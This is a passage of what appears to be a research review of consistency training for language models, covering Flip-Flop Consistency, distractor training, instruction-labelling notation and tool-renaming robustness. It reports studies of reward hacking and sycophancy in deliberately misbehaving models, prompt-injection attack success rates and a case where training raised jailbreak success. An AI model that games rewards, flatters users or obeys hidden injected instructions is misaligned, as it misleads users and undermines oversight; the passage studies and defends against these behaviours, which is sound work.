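C is the average of −log p(label) over the versions. F measures how far the less confident versions are from the average of the confident ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. When all versions confidently agree, F contributes nothing. J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the confident versions. The researchers fix λ and β in advance, while w grows as the label becomes less likely under the other versions.

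Swarm distillation, an earlier method, uses no label. It pairs up versions of an input and trains the model to match its predictions within each pair, which in effect pulls the prediction for every version towards the average. Suppose the model gives answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 on five versions. The average is 0.56, so swarm distillation would make the model much less confident on the versions where it was confident, and a small disturbance could still change the answer. Flip-Flop Consistency, if it used the two most confident versions as its target, would pull the others towards 0.85.

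The table shows results for the Qwen model. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, scaled from 0 to 100 and averaged over versions. Agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen versions get the same answer.

| Dataset | F1, untrained | F1, swarm | F1, Flip-Flop | Agreement, untrained | Agreement, swarm | Agreement, Flip-Flop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 85.4 | 84.7 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 97.3 |
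| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 35.4 | 34.9 | 70.3 | 50.9 | 51.0 | 77.0 |
| ANLI R1 (inference) | 39.2 | 38.8 | 58.4 | 52.3 | 50.9 | 78.9 |
| CB (inference) | 31.7 | 34.3 | 31.8 | 46.7 | 40.8 | 50.3 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 11.5 | 14.6 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.0 |
| *Average of all eleven* | 47.5 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 66.9 | 66.5 | 78.5 |

Flip-Flop Consistency raised average agreement by 11.62 points and average F1 by 8.94, so the model became both more consistent and more accurate. Swarm distillation lowered agreement by 0.38 points and raised F1 by 1.40. For the Llama model, Flip-Flop Consistency raised agreement by 14.21 points and F1 by 7.98.

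Nearly all of the improvement comes from the majority label. With only the first two steps, Qwen's agreement rose by 11.68 points and its F1 by 8.36, so pulling disagreeing versions towards confident ones added about half a point of F1 and nothing to agreement. The gains are uneven, with HellaSwag and ANLI R1 accounting for more than half of the total rise in F1.

The HellaSwag result is odd because the untrained model's majority labels had an F1 of only 37.8 on a separate set of questions, yet the model trained on such labels reached 70.3. The untrained model may have been able to answer more questions correctly than its scores showed. Hejabi and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed answers, the kind of rigid scoring that Hua and colleagues criticised, and training may have taught the model to express what it had already learned in the expected form.

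The method also relies on some labels. The researchers used validation questions with known answers to choose the settings for each dataset and which stage of training to keep. For StoryCloze, they had 1,000 labelled validation questions and only 871 unlabelled questions for training. Someone with that many labels could train on them directly, but the paper doesn't compare the two approaches.

### Other datasets and new templates

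To test transfer, Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen on each of eight datasets in turn and tested it on the other ten. F1 rose in 74 of the 80 pairings, by 7.61 points on average, and agreement rose in 64, by 7.49 points. Training on COPA, which has just 300 training questions about causes and effects, raised F1 on the other datasets by 11.8 points. These gains nearly match those from training and testing on the same dataset, which also suggests that the model mainly learned how to answer this kind of question, whatever the subject.

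The training also improved F1 and agreement on new templates. The researchers tested this on four inference datasets, training on some templates and testing on five others. Adding more training templates generally helped. However, all the templates came from one public collection, and the study did not test typing errors, distractors or any other kind of perturbation.

### A right majority and a wrong one

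The method works as intended on StoryCloze. Suppose the model chooses the right ending for four of the five versions of a question and the wrong one for the fifth. Its answers match in 12 of the 20 ordered pairs of versions, so agreement is 0.6. Training pushes the fifth answer towards the majority answer, which is correct. If that succeeds, accuracy on the question rises from 80% to 100% and agreement rises to 1. StoryCloze's majority labels had an F1 of 89.2 on the validation questions, so the model was usually trained towards the right answer.

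In WiC, the model must say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For "We sat on the bank of the river" and "The boat reached the far bank", the correct answer is "yes". Suppose the model answers "no" to nine of ten versions of this question, so agreement is 72/90, or 0.8. Training then pulls its one correct answer towards "no". Agreement rises to 1 while accuracy falls from 10% to zero, because the model now gives the same wrong answer to every version.

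Something similar happened across the WiC dataset. The majority labels had an F1 of 1.2, apparently because the model answered "no" for nearly every pair. After training, Qwen's agreement rose from 85.0 to 87.0, but its F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. Llama's agreement rose from 59.5 to 65.1, but its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8. Swarm distillation did better than Flip-Flop Consistency on both agreement and F1, perhaps because a confident minority still affects an average.

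A vote over the ten versions would have given the same wrong answer, but a user could have seen that one version produced a yes and checked the answer. Training on the majority answer removes the disagreement, so the user gets no such warning. Without labelled validation questions to show when F1 is falling, training could also continue for longer and do more damage.

The skip rule offers limited protection. On WiC, 99.6% of the validation questions had a strict majority. When a question has two possible answers and an odd number of versions, there is always a strict majority, even if the model answers at random. StoryCloze and WinoGrande both have two answers and five versions, so the method never skipped a question in either. Where the rule does apply, it removes the most unstable questions from training.

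In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found a similar danger in 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. They applied seven kinds of consistency training, which trains a model to give consistent answers. One kind kept an answer for training only if it matched across at least two answer formats. The best methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how a task is scored, in 80% of runs. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. In this test, a sycophantic model would agree with a user who said, for example, that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6). Africa and Mani argue that consistency training suppresses brittle faults and reinforces stable ones.

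They also found that training a model on its own answers, without selecting for consistency, explained much of the reduction in brittle faults. This control matters for Flip-Flop Consistency too, because a researcher can only show how much the majority vote contributes by comparing it with training on the model's answers to one randomly chosen version.

### Training with distractors

With an answer key, a researcher can train a model to give the right answer despite a distractor. Lee and colleagues built a training set that mixes clean questions with questions that have a distractor, a helpful hint or both. They compared several remedies on three of the models from their benchmark. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and a judge model rewards the correct ones. Their own method adds a reward when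 the model copies or paraphrases the helpful information before answering.

The table gives ordinary averages over the benchmark's eleven datasets when each problem came with a written distractor, calculated from the paper's individual scores.

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 26.8 | 50.3 |
| Better prompt | 35.5 | 33.2 | 50.9 |
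| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.2 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 40.8 | 39.7 | 50.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer and evidence | 42.9 | 42.4 | 52.7 |

Rewarding the use of evidence gave the best average for all three models, though it added only 2.4 points for the largest. The paper reports much bigger relative gains, up to 306% for the Llama model, because it uses harmonic means. Its score of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents after this training looks wrong, since the eleven scores in that row have a harmonic mean of 44.6.

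Supervised fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting earlier skills. Three methods that automatically rewrite or reorganise the prompt didn't noticeably help, partly because they sometimes discarded information the model needed.

Some remedies also made models worse at using relevant context. On the three datasets of questions about documents, with random documents added, Qwen3-4B averaged 58.2 before training. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 34.2, and rewarding only the final answer cut it to 53.4. Rewarding evidence as well gave 57.7, almost the original level. When only the final answer is rewarded, a model that ignores every passage and guesses well earns as much as one that reads the right passage, so it makes sense that rewarding evidence would help.

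Training with the evidence reward also raised accuracy on problems without distractors. It is less clear how well the gains would carry over to unfamiliar distractors, because the researchers used the same procedure to write the misleading distractors for the training set and the benchmark. The questions and random texts in the two sets did come from different sources.

Training with distractors doesn't always make a model better at reasoning. In *SUPERNOVA*, Suvarna, Phan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. They also rewrote the questions to make them harder without changing the answers, for example by adding a flawed line of reasoning or a misleading context. The model trained on the original questions solved 22.8% of a set of hard reasoning problems in at least one of eight attempts. Models trained on a mixture of original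 and rewritten questions solved between 18.3% and 22.6%.

This comparison somewhat favours the original questions. The researchers had chosen that training set because it scored best among ten mixtures on the same problems, so part of its score was probably luck. They also measured general reasoning rather than resistance to distractors, which may still have improved.

### Marking which instruction counts

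A model may be distracted because it fails to distinguish the instruction it should follow from the rest of the prompt. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a notation that gives every instruction and every piece of data its own label. A separate command specifies which instruction to carry out and which data to use. This removes the ambiguity in Golsefid's tests, where one message contained both a problem and a contradictory directive.

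The researchers trained two Granite models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 4.4 million examples in this notation. About 133,000 of them contained one to three competing instructions and up to three pieces of irrelevant data, but kept the same target answer. Another 130,000 had a malicious instruction hidden in the data.

Compared with versions trained in the usual chat format, the attack success rate on a benchmark that hides instructions in the text of ordinary language tasks fell from 100% to 0.1% for the smaller model and from 96.3% to 0.02% for the larger. On a benchmark that hides instructions in the output of software tools, it fell from 99.2% to 5.6% for the smaller model and from 52.8% to 3.1% for the larger. In a separate test of hidden instructions, the smaller model resisted 90.3% of attacks like those it had trained on and 79.0% of less familiar ones, while the larger resisted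 83.6% and 75.9%.

These results show that the models rarely obeyed the wrong instruction, but not whether they answered the original question correctly. Average capability was unchanged for the smaller model and fell by 1.4 points for the larger one, whose mathematics score fell by 4.5 points. Scores on calling software tools, which requires reading the supplied descriptions, fell by less than half a point for both models, so there is no sign of a general failure to use context. Shbita and colleagues don't report a model trained without the distractor examples, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from those examples. The notation and the examples of hidden instructions may explain most of it.

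### Training towards the clean answer

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained models to respond to a perturbed prompt as they do to the clean one. Most of their perturbations put pressure on the model, such as a user adding "I think it's (B)" to a multiple-choice question. One method trains the model to write the answer it gave without the remark. Three others train it to reproduce its internal states from the clean prompt at the words the two prompts share, with each method matching one of the residual stream, the activity inside the MLPs or the attention weights. Kukreja and colleagues restored the clean state for single prompts, and these three methods aim to make that restoration permanent.

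Matching internal states greatly reduced the bias that user suggestions introduce into answers. On a scale where a model scores 1 before this training, matching attention weights lowered the average bias of five models to 0.019 on new examples. General capability hardly changed. But a model that ignored everything users said, including correct remarks, would also score perfectly on this measure.

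Training against one kind of pressure sometimes helped with another and sometimes made it worse. Training Gemma-3-27B on its clean answers to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, also lowered its score for bias from user suggestions from 1 to 0.42. But training the same model to stay calm when users kept rejecting its answers raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%, probably because the model had learned to keep engaging when it should have refused.

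Africa and Mani also tested training towards the clean answer, and sycophancy rose in most of their runs. The results may differ because their models had first learned to confirm users' answers, while Gautam and colleagues started from ordinary released assistants.

### The same tools under new names

An AI agent chooses software tools by reading a list of their names and descriptions, and renaming the tools can make it fail. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) tested AgentLM-7B on a simulated shopping website, where it had two actions, "search" and "click". Renaming them "find" and "press" cut its reward from 78.9 to 5.5. The researchers then trained the model to behave under neutral names as the released model did under the original ones, and its reward with "find" and "press" rose to 76.0. When they swapped the original names, so that "search" meant click and "click"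 meant search, both the released model and the retrained one scored zero.

A larger experiment combined training on known answers with a consistency penalty. The alterations replaced tool names with neutral codes, added an inferior version of each tool and shuffled the list. The penalty applied when the model's choices from the altered list differed from its choices from the original. The next table shows how each step affected the share of correct calls. The test lists were altered in ways the models had not seen in training.

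| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, original list | Qwen2.5-3B, altered lists | Qwen3.5-4B, original list | Qwen3.5-4B, altered lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 73.3% | 40.6% | 84.8% | 76.4% |
| Same model, neutral names at test time | 70.7% | 49.5% | 84.6% | 73.4% |
| Training on altered lists as well | 74.0% | 54.2% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Consistency penalty as well | 74.9% | 56.1% | 85.0% | 80.7% |

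For the smaller model, neutral names account for 8.9 points of the improvement, training on altered lists for another 4.7, and the consistency penalty for 1.9. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per setting, which is too few to confirm an effect as small as the penalty's.

Most of the altered lists added a cheaper or faster tool, which made the new tool the correct choice, so they were not controlled perturbations in the strict sense. With typing errors or distractor tools, where the correct call stayed the same, the smaller model scored 71.6% with ordinary training and 72.2% with the full method. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from better use of relevant information in the descriptions.

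The choice of training perturbations mattered more than the penalty. When Tajdini and colleagues replaced the twins and the shuffling with a single added tool, the smaller model learned to rely on position. It was right 70.8% of the time when the correct tool came first and 16.5% when the costlier tool came first. On longer tasks with a simulated customer, the larger model trained with the full method had the smallest gap between original and altered lists. However, the larger model with ordinary training earned a higher reward on both.
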